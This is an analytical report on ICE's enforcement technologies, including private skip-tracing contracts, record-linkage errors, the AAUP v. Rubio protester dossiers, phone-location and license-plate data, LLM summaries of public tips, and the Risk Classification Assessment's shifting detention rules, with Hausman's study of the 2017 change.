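It is unclear how ICE would train these officers, whether anyone could audit their searches, or how a person could challenge a wrong match. The wider rollout could also make matches less reliable, even with the same software, because local police meet far more people with no immigration record than ICE officers do on a planned operation. If local police scan people routinely, the people they scan will be more like the hypothetical group in which only 200 of 1,000 were in the gallery, and a larger share of the matches will be wrong.

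## Skip tracing: paying contractors to find addresses

Face recognition helps officers only when the person is in front of them. ICE also has a long list of people it has yet to find. In December 2025 it hired private firms to find them through skip tracing, a service that debt collectors and bail bondsmen have long used. The firms report to ERO, whose officers make any arrests.

### From a list of names to a report

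ICE first described the program on October 31, 2025, in a request for information, which asks companies for comments before an agency invites bids. The draft in ICE's *Skip Tracing / Process Serving* had these steps:

1. ICE sends a firm a batch of about 10,000 people, with identifying information and an address for each.
2. The firm searches public records, commercial data and social media to check the address or find a newer one.
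3. For more certainty, the firm can send someone to the home or, failing that, the workplace.
4. The visitor takes time-stamped photographs, or explains why that was not appropriate, and notes the length and outcome of the visit.
5. Within 90 days, the firm reports a location or tells ICE that it cannot find the person.

The formal solicitation in November was much larger. It covered about 1.5 million cases and gave each firm roughly 50,000 addresses a month, according to *Skip Tracing Services* (2025), a page on the federal contract tracker HigherGov. The trade site GovCon Wire reported that firms had to try all their technological tools before visiting anyone.

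ICE considered giving contractors access to its own databases but dropped the idea. Cameron reported in *ICE Offers Up to $280 Million to Immigrant-Tracking ‘Bounty Hunter’ Firms* that DHS instead exports a packet of data on each person. The packets include names, birth dates, addresses and contact information, according to the American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Private Bounty Hunters Use AI to Track Immigrants*.

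The figure of 50,000 names a month is probably a maximum. Thirteen firms working at that rate would get through 1.5 million names in about ten weeks, but their contracts last two years. *Follow the Money* (Chapin, Wriston and m., 2026) puts the original task at 1.2 million people over two years, which averages fewer than 4,000 a month for each firm.

### $1.2 billion in ceilings, far less in orders

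By January 2026, ICE had contracts with 13 firms on which it could spend up to $1.2 billion combined, according to Scripps News' *Small companies score big contracts to search for undocumented immigrants*. ICE commits money only when it places an order, and it may not pay until later. Most of the firms had not yet received any payments.

The firms vary widely. Capgemini Government Solutions, a federal consultancy, has the highest reported ceiling, at over $365 million. Others include the military contractor SOS International and Fraud Inc., which its president runs from an apartment in Texas. For five of the firms, public records give both a ceiling and an early commitment:

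| Firm | Ceiling | Early commitment | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS International | $123 million | $1,642,226 | 1.3% |
| BI Incorporated | $121 million | $1.6 million | 1.3% |
| Constellation | $57.8 million | $767,469 | 1.3% |
| Fraud Inc. | $25.6 million | $348,000 | 1.4% |
| Response AI Solutions | $9.7 million | $127,900 | 1.3% |

These figures come from HigherGov, Federal Compass' *Skip Tracing Services Nationwide for ICE* and two articles by The Intercept. One of the articles, *ICE Hires Immigrant Bounty Hunters From Private Prison Company GEO Group* (2025), described BI's $1.6 million as already paid. That sum was more likely an order than a payment, since the contracts were only days old.

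On August 26, 2026, ICE placed $57.1 million in new orders with 14 firms. Each order was almost exactly three times the size of the firm's first, according to *ICE triples its orders to the private firms hunting immigrants* (Isenberg, 2026), a republished Project Salt Box report. Constellation's order rose from $767,468.75 to $2,302,406.25, and its two orders together come to about 5% of its ceiling. If the first round was a third the size of the second, ICE has committed about $76 million, or 6%, of the program's $1.2 billion.

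The uniform increases in order size suggest that ICE did not send more names to the firms with the most accurate reports, since those firms' orders should then have grown faster than the others. ICE may reward accuracy through bonuses instead, but the order sizes don't show that it does.

The dollar value of the orders also limits how much fieldwork the firms can have done. Constellation's first order covered about five months. That works out to about $3 a name at 50,000 names a month, too little for many visits, or nearly $40 a name at 4,000 a month. Either the firms received far fewer names than the maximum, or they did most of the work at a desk.

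The contracts are not public, and their terms seem to have changed after the solicitation. ICE had promised each firm at least $7.5 million in work and set a maximum of $281.25 million. But Capgemini's contract has a higher ceiling, and EnProVera could earn less than $3 million in total, according to The Intercept's *10 Companies Have Already Made $1 Million as ICE Bounty Hunters* (2025). Other terms in the procurement documents may also have changed.

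### Linking records to the right person

Before a firm can check an address, it has to decide which records belong to the person ICE wants, a step called record linkage. A phone account and a car registration rarely share an identification number with an immigration file, so software or an analyst compares names, birth dates, past addresses and phone numbers. If enough of these match, the software or analyst treats the records as belonging to the same person.

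A name alone is weak evidence. Suppose one adult in 5,000 has the same name as the man ICE is looking for. In a metropolitan area with 2 million adults, 400 people would have that name. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, about eight of the others would share his birth year, but the chance that any of them shared his exact birth date would be only about 2%.

Among the country's roughly 260 million adults, some 52,000 would have his name, and about three others would also have his birth date. A match on name and full birth date is therefore strong evidence if the firm knows roughly where he lives, but much weaker if he could have moved to any state, which is when ICE most needs a skip tracer.

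Other errors can occur even when the firm has found the right family or the right house:

| Source of error | Why the records seem to fit | Whom officers might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with the same name | The name and birth year agree | A stranger |
| A relative | They share a surname, a past address, a phone plan or a car | Family members, who may have a different immigration status |
| A former tenancy | The man did live there, and old records still list him | The new tenants |

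Biometric Update warns that automated skip tracing relies on commercial and open-source data that can be "inaccurate, outdated, or misleading". How often such data mislead ICE's contractors is unknown. The American Immigration Council notes that ICE has not disclosed which databases the contractors use, how the data are verified or how mistakes are corrected.

ICE's draft recommended using several sources to reach a high level of confidence. That helps only if the sources are independent. Data companies buy records from one another, so three databases may all contain the same old electricity account. A contractor could also search a commercial database that already supplies addresses to ELITE. ICE would then get the same address from two systems, even though it came from a single record.

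Some contractors have better information from other work. BI has years of GPS data from the ankle monitors it supplies for ICE, which The Intercept suggests would be valuable for skip tracing. DHS has also chosen Response AI Solutions to run its self-deportation program, in which the firm will contact people who sign up to leave the country, according to *DHS Taps ResponseAI, an ICE Skip-Tracing Contractor, to Run Self-Deportation Contract* (Chapin, Wriston and m., 2026). It is not clear whether either firm is allowed to use this information to find people for ICE.

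### What a photograph of a house verifies

A visit can catch some of these errors, depending on what the visitor sees. A time-stamped photograph of a house is evidence that the house exists and that someone was outside it at that time, but not of who lives there. A photograph of the man being traced as he unlocks the front door would be much better evidence, though he could be staying there only for the week.

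*ICE Plans to Spend $180 Million on Bounty Hunters to Stalk Immigrants* (Cox, 2025) reports that ICE also expects utility bills or other proof of residence, and employment records. These connect a name to an address, which a picture of a house cannot do. But an electricity bill in a man's name might be for his parents' apartment.

Contractors who visit an address have few ways to find out by asking whether the person lives there. They do not get government credentials, and ICE's draft barred them from discussing the nature of a case with anyone else. That rule protects the person's privacy but also limits what contractors can ask neighbors.

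The draft defined "verify" more loosely than most people would. A firm's visit to a location counted as verification whether it confirmed that the person lived or worked there, ruled the address out, or was inconclusive. The number of verified locations a firm reported could therefore be much higher than the number of people it had found. ICE may have tightened the definition in the final contracts.

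### The AI agents

One of the contractors, AI Solutions 87, sells "AI agents", programs that can carry out a series of searches with little human direction. The company advertises that the agents "deliver rapid acceleration in finding persons of interest and mapping their entire network". 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* found that ICE had paid the company hundreds of thousands of dollars for services to ERO.

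The payments do not show whether its agents have worked on a real case, how often they find the right person, or whether anyone checks their results before ICE receives them.

ICE may have given AI Solutions 87 the same kind of order as the other contractors, for finding addresses, rather than buying software from it. The company's contract has a ceiling of more than $48 million, and 1.3% of that is about $640,000, which fits the reported payments. ICE told bidders to supply their own skip tracing tools, so the company might use its AI agents itself, and ICE officers may never see them.

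There is even less evidence about AI at the other firms. The American Immigration Council says that contractors are increasingly using AI and names three with AI experience, including SOS International. The Intercept found that SOS International's website mentions large language models in its government work. Neither source describes a search for a person on ICE's list.

If the agents work as advertised, their network maps could have a larger effect than their speed. A faster search might lead ICE to arrest someone it already wants sooner, while a map of that person's relatives and associates could give ICE the names of people it was not looking for. But ICE's draft asked only for the locations of the people on its list, so it is unclear whether the company gives ICE these maps.

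### Paid for speed, and perhaps for accuracy

According to Cameron, ICE pays firms a fixed price per case plus bonuses for speed and accuracy, and asked them to propose their own bonus rates. The American Immigration Council reports bonuses for verifying a location within 7 or 14 days. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents* also describes bonuses in the August orders for how many people a firm locates. The rates are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate how much a firm earns from a fast report or loses from a wrong one.

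ICE officials told contractors that "the overall desire is to complete cases as quickly as possible", according to Washington Post reporting quoted by The Marshall Project (2026). The president of Fraud Inc. told Scripps News that he aims to find as many people as possible to earn the bonuses.

In January 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill to stop DHS from outsourcing skip tracing. Critics call the arrangement a bounty system, but the comparison is only partly fair. If firms receive the fixed price even when they find no one, they have less reason to guess than a bounty hunter who is paid only for a capture. ICE's draft also proposed incentives for "minimal errors".

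But a firm has to worry about errors only if ICE discovers them. Suppose a quick visit leaves a contractor 70% sure a man lives at an address. Watching the house until he comes home would raise that to 95% and cost another $60. If ICE discovers one in five wrong addresses, the extra work lowers the chance of a discovered error from 6% to 1%. The firm would gain from the extra work only if each discovered error cost it more than $1,200 ($60 ÷ 0.05). If the wait also made the firm miss a speed bonus, the penalty would have to be higher.

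BI has an additional incentive to find more people because its parent company, GEO Group, runs detention centers for ICE. GEO can earn money when BI finds someone and again when ICE detains that person. This doesn't give BI a reason to supply wrong addresses, since GEO earns nothing from detention when ICE finds an empty house.

### Would ICE have gone there anyway?

A contractor's report can affect where officers go, when they go and who else is there. It does not determine whether ICE wants to find the people in the packets, because they are already on ICE's list.

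If officers arrest a man at a new address from the contractor's report, that report was probably decisive, unless ICE already had the address from ELITE or a tip.

If the contractor confirms the address ICE already had, officers might have gone there eventually without the report. But ICE cannot visit 1.5 million people at once, and a recent photograph of a man outside his home is a good reason to visit him first. The report could then determine when he is arrested, which matters if he is waiting for a decision on a visa application or an appeal.

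When contractors cannot confirm a man's home address, ICE wants them to look for his workplace. Officers who go there may meet dozens of his coworkers, rather than the family they might meet at his home. A failed search for his home can therefore lead officers to a place with more opportunities for collateral arrests.

It is unclear how much of a contractor's evidence the arresting officers see. ICE's draft required photographs, documents and a written account of each visit. It did not explicitly require a list of the databases searched or any records that showed a different address. So an officer could receive an electricity bill for a house in Ohio and never learn that another database listed the same man at an address in Texas.

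No public account appears to connect a particular arrest to a contractor's report. According to the American Immigration Council, ICE documents shared with The Washington Post state that the contractors' information "may lead to raids". The documents indicate what the reports are for, but they don't show that any officer has consulted one. If an arrest report mentioned only a "last known address", neither the person arrested nor their lawyer could tell that a contractor had supplied it.

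ICE could use its records to estimate the program's effect on arrests. Because it sends names out in batches, some people's names reach a contractor months before others'. Suppose ICE chose the batches at random within each region, and over the same period arrested 6% of the people whose names it had sent out and 4% of those still waiting. The program would then have led to about two extra arrests for every 100 names sent. If ICE instead started with the people it most wanted to arrest, some of that difference would reflect its priorities.

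## Social media, phone location and license plate searches

Skip tracers start with the name of someone ICE already wants to find. In the spring of 2025, ICE analysts searched public websites to help decide which student protesters the government should try to deport. The officials responsible described the process under oath in American Association of University Professors v. Rubio (AAUP v. Rubio), a lawsuit that two associations of academics brought against the Trump administration.

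The nine-day trial in Boston in July 2025 produced an unusually full account of how open-source intelligence can lead to an immigration arrest. The term means information from public or purchasable sources, such as social media. The testimony described people reading websites, although press reports had said the government would use AI to find protesters.

### Five thousand names

In January 2025 President Trump issued two executive orders, one aimed at noncitizens who support terrorists and the other at antisemitism. In early March, leaders of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), ICE's investigative arm, told its Office of Intelligence to look into campus protesters. Peter Hatch, who runs the office, testified that someone in the department's leadership, whom he could not recall, told him to review the names on Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred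 of the United States, Israel and Jews. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Deportation Ruling* (2025), the site listed more than 5,000 people, and Hatch had not known of it before March.

Hatch's office often investigates tips from outsiders, but he called this case "unique" because the list was so long, The Harvard Crimson reported. His team also took names from the group Betar U.S. and from HSI's leaders. To get through all the names, he assembled a "Tiger Team" of analysts from units that normally work on terrorism, counterintelligence, cybercrime and trade.

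The office usually writes a dossier, called a report of analysis, on everyone it reviews. This time there were so many names that the analysts wrote reports only on people who had taken part in protests.

| Stage | Who was responsible | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Names to review | Canary Mission, plus smaller lists | More than 5,000 |
| Reports of analysis | Hatch's analysts | 100 to 200 |
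| Referrals to the State Department | Andre Watson, head of HSI's National Security Division | Everyone whose case reached him |
| Memos recommending action | John Armstrong, the State Department's top consular official | 15 to 20 memos reviewed by July 2025 |

The last two rows come from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AAUP v. Rubio Daily Trial Updates* (2025). The institute represents the plaintiffs.

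The first drop, from 5,000 names to at most 200 reports, is weak evidence of how selective the analysts were, since the list presumably included many U.S. citizens, whom ICE cannot deport. The second drop is more informative. Watson testified that he had never declined to refer a case, so his review did not cause it. Either Hatch's office passed on only some of its reports, or State Department staff dropped cases before they reached Armstrong. Although Watson signed the letters, whoever made that cut had more influence over the arrests than he did.

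### From a dossier to an arrest

Armstrong could revoke a student's visa himself, because the law leaves revocation to the State Department's discretion. Permanent residents have more protection. To make them deportable for lawful speech, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had to personally determine that their presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest. The government could identify only four earlier uses of this power, all in the 1990s and none involving speech in the United States.

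The judge allowed the plaintiffs to obtain documents on five people. The dates below come from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech*.

| Person | Status | Report of analysis | Memo recommending action | Days between | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud Khalil | Permanent resident | March 6 | March 8 | 2 | Arrested March 8 |
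| Yunseo Chung | Permanent resident | March 6 | March 8 | 2 | Court order prevented her arrest |
| Badar Khan Suri | Exchange visa | March 10 | March 15 | 5 | Arrested |
| Mohsen Mahdawi | Permanent resident | March 12 | March 15 | 3 | Arrested |
| Rümeysa Öztürk | Student visa | March 17 | March 21 | 4 | Arrested |

Much of the material in the reports was publicly available online. Khan Suri's report contained links to his Georgetown University page and details of his course from Coursicle, a class-listing site, according to The Hoya's *DHS Targeted Khan Suri for Academic Speech, Lawyers Allege*. It also repeated outsiders' claims that he spread "Hamas propaganda". Öztürk's included her Canary Mission profile and an opinion piece she had co-written criticizing the president of Tufts University.

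These reports almost certainly determined the State Department's decisions. When Armstrong recommended action against Khalil, Chung and Mahdawi, he relied only on the reports and Watson's letters. He also warned Rubio that DHS had found no other ground for deporting them. In Khan Suri's case, his staff looked for more public evidence of antisemitic conduct, found none, and deferred to DHS.

The memo on Öztürk acknowledged that DHS had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public statements supporting terrorism. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation, according to the plaintiffs' appeal brief, AAUP (2026).

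In these five cases, the legal ground for arrest came from the search results, whereas an address from ELITE helps officers find someone they already have a legal ground to arrest.

It is harder to say whether Canary Mission determined whom officials chose. Khalil had been a lead negotiator for protesters at Columbia University, and the agent in charge of his arrest heard that Rubio or the White House was interested in him. Officials could easily have picked him without the website. Öztürk was much less prominent, so officials are less likely to have picked her without a list that included her.

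Claims also grew stronger as they moved between offices. In a letter about Khalil, Watson expressed concern that protesters had distributed flyers written by Hamas, but neither alleged nor offered evidence that Khalil had done so. Four days later, the White House press secretary said that Khalil had handed them out.

### The ruling and the appeals

On September 30, 2025, Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by using arrest and deportation to silence noncitizens who supported Palestinians. Armstrong had denied that any such policy existed. In January 2026 Young set the policy aside. He also ordered that if a member of either association challenged an adverse change in immigration status, courts should presume the change was retaliation unless the government proved otherwise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University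 Professors v. Rubio*.

The government appealed in February, and the plaintiffs cross-appealed because Young had not issued the injunction they wanted. In April the First Circuit suspended the presumption of retaliation. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that both sides have filed their briefs and that the court has not set a date for argument. According to the plaintiffs, the government doesn't explicitly dispute Young's findings of fact. If so, the court may leave in place his account of how names led to arrests even if it rejects his legal conclusions.

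A second judge, Noël Wise in California, found speech-based deportation policies unconstitutional in August 2026 (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). But the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that reviews immigration judges' decisions, ordered Mahdawi's removal on December 4. It held that deporting him for lawful speech would not violate the First Amendment, according to the ACLU's *Mohsen Mahdawi Appeals Deportation Order Based on Lawful Speech* (2026). He has appealed.

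Young objected to punishing people for their views. His reasoning would not stop analysts from searching the same websites for evidence of violence.

### Did AI choose anyone?

On March 6, 2025, Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, in an effort called "Catch and Revoke". The reports about Khalil and Chung have the same date. Many readers have since assumed that AI picked out the students ICE arrested.

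In describing how HSI made its reports, the court mentions analysts but no AI tool. Hatch testified that he needed the Tiger Team because a small group would have taken six months to get through 5,000 names. If software had been doing the screening, he would have had less reason to take analysts off counterterrorism work.

This doesn't prove that nobody used AI. Hatch declined to give more detail about how analysts identified support for terrorism. The plaintiffs were trying to prove that the government punished speech, so they had little reason to ask what software it used.

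The trial also covered only some of the visa revocations. Rubio said in March 2025 that the administration might have revoked more than 300 student visas, Good Morning America reported. HSI wrote at most about 200 reports on protesters, and Armstrong had reviewed no more than 20 memos by July. Unless Rubio's figure was far too high, many of those revocations happened some other way.

A State Department cable dated February 28, 2025, also called "Catch and Revoke", told consular officers to monitor visa holders through government law enforcement systems and generally to revoke a visa if they caught someone misusing it. A May update reported that revocations had risen 150% from the same period in 2024. An officer following the cable could revoke a visa because of a database alert about an arrest, without AI or any HSI report.

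Axios and the witnesses could therefore both be right. The State Department might have used AI on a large group of visa holders while HSI's analysts worked through Canary Mission by hand. But the evidence suggests that the five documented cases came from the analysts' work.

### Social media search and monitoring

Commercial products can do some of this work faster. Search products take a name, email address or username and look for accounts that may belong to the same person. Monitoring products use words, places or groups to flag accounts that officers had not asked about.

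Someone has already chosen whom to look up before running a social media search, but the results can still decide the case. A monitoring alert may be why officers notice a person at all. Either way, someone has to establish who runs the account. As in skip tracing, a matching name and birth year could fit several people, and a profile photograph might be years old or show someone else.

404 Media has reported that ICE bought access to Tangles, a social media product from the surveillance company Penlink. The purchase does not show that the tool led to an arrest.

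The AAUP trial is still the best evidence that social media searches have led to arrests, because the reports on Khalil, Mahdawi and others cited posts. Analysts could have found those posts with an ordinary search engine or through Canary Mission, and the court does not credit any commercial product in its account.

The trial exhibits also include two 2025 cables that expanded the vetting of visa applicants. The title of one cable mentions social media. Vetting mainly affects whether applicants get a visa, so the cables are weak evidence about arrests inside the country.

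### Tying a phone to a home

Many phone apps share their users' locations with advertising companies. Each location comes with a time and an advertising identifier, a device code that does not include the owner's name. Data brokers collect and sell these records.

Linking a device to a home usually takes three steps:

1. The user draws a shape on a map, around a factory for example, and the software lists the devices that were inside it.
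2. The software follows each device over several weeks and finds where it usually stays overnight.
3. The user looks up who lives at that address.

The second step can be quite reliable. If a phone reports its location on 20 nights and is at the same house on 18 of them, its owner probably sleeps there. The third step is less reliable because a house may have four adults, each with a phone. In an apartment building, the coordinates may not show the floor, so a phone could belong to any of 40 people in 20 apartments.

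Suppose ICE knows that a man works at a factory with 200 employees but doesn't know where he lives. The phone location data include 60 of the employees' phones. If his phone is as likely to be included as anyone else's, there is a 30% chance that the data include it. An officer who picked one of the 60 phones at random and followed it home would have a 1 in 200 chance of finding him (0.3 ÷ 60).

An old file showing that the man used to live in a particular suburb would help a great deal. If only three of the 60 phones spend the night there, the officer has three homes to check. But if the man has moved or his phone is not in the data, all three phones belong to his coworkers. The location records don't show whether any of these people are in the country lawfully.

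In February 2020, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that ICE had used commercial location data to help identify immigrants it later arrested. This is the strongest public claim that the method has led to arrests. It suggests ICE relied on the data in some cases, but it doesn't show whether officers would have found the same people without it.

ICE has since bought Webloc, Penlink's phone location product. 404 Media obtained material describing how Webloc can monitor phones in a neighborhood and follow them home. This is good evidence of what ICE bought and what the product can do, but it does not connect the product to an arrest.

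### License plate readers

When officers in Oregon looked up license plates by hand, they learned who owned each vehicle. A license plate reader is a camera with software that records a plate number with the time and place, so a collection of its records can show where a car has been.

Officers can search license plate camera records to find a street where a car is often parked at night, which may reveal where its owner has moved. They can also add a plate to an alert list and learn when a camera next records it. Both methods locate the car but don't show who is driving it. The software can also misread a plate, for example by confusing a B with an 8, and return a different car's owner.

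The Oregon testimony is strong evidence that registration lookups can lead to arrests, but it should not count as evidence about automated license plate readers, because the officers sat near the cars and could see the plates themselves. An arrest report that mentions only a "plate check" could refer to a plate seen by an officer or one captured by a reader.

ICE has its own license plate reader tool, called License Plate Capture and Analysis. DHS says the tool became operational in September 2025 and classified it as high-impact. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS moved the tool back to pilot status in its July 2026 inventory update. ICE gave no reason for the change. It also deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress".

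Calling the tool a pilot may allow ICE to keep using it without finishing the safeguards. Federal policy gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to stop using high-impact tools that lacked certain safeguards, but it exempts pilots limited in scale and duration.

ICE may really have scaled the tool back. The number of cameras and officers involved, and a planned end date, would help show whether it did. The new label does not change how officers used the tool in the ten months before July, and the inventory does not show whether that use led to any arrests.

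### Sorting tips from the public

ICE now uses a Palantir service to process tips from the public. The service relies on commercial large language models to save time "reviewing and categorizing" tips, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). ICE did not train the models on its own data. WIRED reported that the service also translates tips and writes a short summary of each.

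A summary can affect which tip an officer reads first. Suppose someone writes:

> My landlord's cousin is staying in the back house. We argued about parking and he threatened me. I heard he was deported once.

One accurate summary of a tenant's report would be "Previously deported man reported at known address; made threats." Another would be "Tenant reports parking dispute with landlord's relative; secondhand claim of past deportation." An officer with a long queue would probably open the first much sooner. Neither summary contains evidence that the man was ever deported, and the tenant has a reason to want him gone.

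If the officer opens the full tip, she can see that the claim is hearsay and check it against immigration records. But if a summary makes an important tip look trivial, she may never open the tip and discover the mistake. If 500 tips arrive in a day and staff have time to read 100, the order in which they read them determines which 400 go unread.

ICE could test for this by having staff read a random sample of low-priority tips in full, without seeing the summaries, and compare their judgments with the software's output. The agency could also record whether an officer opened the original tip before acting on it.

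The inventory shows that ICE has deployed the service, but not that the summaries determine the reading order or that any particular arrest began with a summary.

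## The Risk Classification Assessment: a recommendation to detain or release

Face matches, address scores and social media searches help ICE find and arrest people. ICE then makes a custody determination. Since January 2013, officers across the country have had software called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) that recommends whether to detain or release the person.

DHS designed the RCA to reserve detention for people who are dangerous or likely to abscond. Critics inside and outside the government had complained that immigration detention had become indistinguishable from criminal imprisonment. Officers had to run the assessment on nearly every adult who entered ICE custody, and it guided between 350,000 and 450,000 decisions a year, as Evans and Koulish reported in *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

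The RCA's influence is better documented than that of any tool described so far. Many of its rules are public, and when ICE changed them abruptly in 2017, a researcher measured how officers' decisions changed.

### Getting hold of the rules

Evans, Koulish and three colleagues asked ICE in 2014 for the rules behind the Risk Classification Assessment. ICE replied that it had no such records, although officials had already described the tool to Congress. The group sued in 2016 and signed a settlement on January 19, 2017, the day before President Trump first took office.

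DHS then released more than 1,700 pages of documents and a spreadsheet, called the rules matrix, that lists the points for each factor and the recommendation for each combination of risks. The group had also asked for the evidence behind the choice of factors and their weights, but received none. The public therefore knows how the RCA calculated a score, but not whether people with high scores were more likely to abscond or commit crimes.

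### From an interview to a recommendation

The RCA uses tables of points that officials chose, so anyone with the rules can work out a result by hand. An assessment has six steps:

1. The officer interviews the person and records any "special vulnerability", such as a serious illness, pregnancy or primary responsibility for a child.
2. The software checks removal orders and the charges in the deportation case to see whether the law requires detention.
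3. It adds up points for danger to the public, mostly from criminal records. Pending and dropped charges count as well as convictions.
4. It adds up points for flight risk, mostly from the interview. Family, a settled address and other community ties subtract points.
5. It converts each total into low, medium or high and looks up the recommendation for that combination.
6. The officer agrees or disagrees, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

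The original RCA had four possible recommendations: release, detain with the option of bond, detain without bond, and "supervisor to determine". When it recommended bond, it calculated the amount as $1,000 for each point in the person's danger and flight risk scores. Someone with six points for danger and three for flight risk would get a bond of $9,000.

The supervisor's screen shows the risk levels and the recommendation. Supervisors can look at the factors behind them but don't have to. If they override the recommendation, they must write an explanation. When the result is "Supervisor to determine", they don't have to explain their decision because there is nothing to override.

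Some of the points are hard to justify as measures of danger. A charge of driving under the influence added seven points, as many as intentional homicide, although the original rules otherwise rated drunk driving a low-severity offense worth two. If ICE detained the driver, the same software also recommended a security level, and for that it scored the offense by severity alone. Evans and Koulish conclude that the designers knew seven points overstated the danger. But the designers may have used two scores because a drunk driver can endanger people on the road without endangering other detainees.

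The rules on gangs are harder to defend. One training example describes a man with gang tattoos who had distanced himself from the gang since his teens and now supported his siblings. Under the manual, officers must give him the same points as an active member. From February 2015, those points alone were enough to classify someone as a high risk to the public.

The check for mandatory detention has also contained legal errors. The RCA treated detention as mandatory for people whose deportation charges concern domestic violence or protection orders, although Congress had not required it. ICE then wrongly told them in its paperwork that an immigration judge could not review their detention.

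### One woman under three sets of rules

Rosa, an invented example, entered the country without inspection in 2006. Police stop her for driving without a license, and a fingerprint match at the jail brings her to ICE. She was convicted of the same offense two years ago. She has lived at the same address for four years with her husband and their U.S. citizen son. Her passport has expired, but her family has hired a lawyer. Her husband shares the care of their son, so the officer records no special vulnerability, and she has no removal order or charge that requires detention.

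Under the original rules, Rosa gets two points for the current charge and two for the recent conviction, so her danger score is 4, the top of the low range. For flight risk, she gets −1 for living with family, −1 for her settled address, −2 for her citizen son and −1 for her lawyer. Her flight risk total of −5 just qualifies as low. With both risks low, the RCA recommends release.

The RCA would have left the decision to a supervisor if she had not had the lawyer, because her flight score would have been −4, which counted as medium. One more traffic conviction would also have left the decision to a supervisor, by raising her danger score to 5.

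ICE then changed the rules twice:

| Rules in force | Danger | Flight risk | Recommendation for Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until January 2014 | 4 (low) | −5 (low) | Release |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 4 (medium) | −10 (low) | Supervisor to determine |
| February 2015 to June 2017 | 0 (low) | −3 (low) | Release |

Rosa's history and family are the same in every row. In 2014 ICE lowered the maximum score for low danger from 4 to 3, so her two minor traffic offenses made her a medium risk. In 2015 it stopped counting most traffic offenses. It also gave less credit for community ties and none for having a lawyer, but it widened the low range for flight risk enough that she stayed in it.

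### How ICE rewrote the recommendations

The same two revisions changed what the RCA recommended for each combination of risks:

| Danger | Flight risk | Until January 2014 | January 2014 to February 2015 | February 2015 to June 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Detain or bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
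| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Detain or bond | Detain or bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Detain or bond | Detain or bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Detain or bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Detain or bond | Detain | Detain |

The table leaves out people whom the law required ICE to detain, people with removal orders and people with special vulnerabilities, who had separate rules.

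ICE made the 2014 changes partly because supervisors kept overriding the RCA's recommendations, 25% of the time in February 2013. The most common reason was expedited removal, a fast-track deportation process. The RCA recommended bond in those cases, but supervisors refused it. The second most common reason was a drunk driving arrest, for which some field offices automatically detained people and others set a standard bond of $25,000.

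ICE changed the tool's scores rather than telling those offices to follow it. Headquarters explained in a memo that it wanted the scores to match "the actual Detain/Release decisions" that officers were making, and it expected fewer overrides as a result. A falling override rate after this change is therefore poor evidence that supervisors had come to trust the RCA.

The 2015 revision followed new enforcement priorities from the Obama administration, which targeted recent arrivals, among others. Someone who entered unlawfully in February 2014 now received 14 points for flight risk, while someone who entered in December 2013 received none. If both had Rosa's family ties, the first would score 11 (high) and the second −3 (low).

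The RCA already had points for family and a settled address, which are reasons to stay in one place that a recent arrival may lack. Evans and Koulish argue that by 2015 the score measured whom the government wanted to deport rather than who was likely to flee. They also argue that this made the detentions unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention on the basis of danger and flight risk.

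The 2015 revision also removed the bond recommendation for everyone. Wherever the table shows "Detain", a supervisor who wanted to offer bond now had to override the RCA and explain why. A detained person could still ask an immigration judge for bond, but that could take weeks. Since 2001, judges had denied bond in about 54% of such hearings.

### The release recommendation disappears

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the release recommendation as well, so the RCA could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also changed the tool to refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and it began recommending detention in more than 90% of cases.

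Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, treated this change as a natural experiment, an event outside a researcher's control that works somewhat like a laboratory test. He used ICE's own data on the RCA's recommendations and on officers' and supervisors' decisions. His method, regression discontinuity in time, tests for a sudden shift in outcomes when a change occurs. The people ICE arrests in the days before and after a software update should be much alike, so if releases fall sharply on the day of the update, the update is the most likely cause.

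He found that they did. ICE released people, outright or on bond, in about 10% of decisions before the change and about 5% after it.

Human officers reviewed cases before and after June 5, and they could still release people. If they had decided each case on its merits and treated the RCA as a formality, the release rate should have stayed near 10%. The fall in that rate is strong evidence that the RCA's output determined about 5 of every 100 decisions, though the study cannot identify which ones.

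### How advice that officers usually rejected could matter

Before the Risk Classification Assessment stopped recommending release, officers overrode its release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode its recommendations to detain.

The table shows how it could still have halved releases. The breakdown is invented, but it fits the pattern that Hausman reports.

| Recommendation | Cases before | Released before | Cases after | Released after |
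|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisor to determine | 270 | 54 | 90 | 18 |
| Detain | 630 | 6 | 910 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |

In this example, the software change moves 280 people into the bottom row: all 100 whom the RCA would have recommended for release, and 180 whom it would have referred to a supervisor. Under the old rules, officers would have released 76 of them (40 from the first group and 36 from the second). If officers had ignored the new recommendation, they would have released those 76 plus the six they were already releasing, 82 in all. They release only 32, so 50 people are in detention because the recommendation changed.

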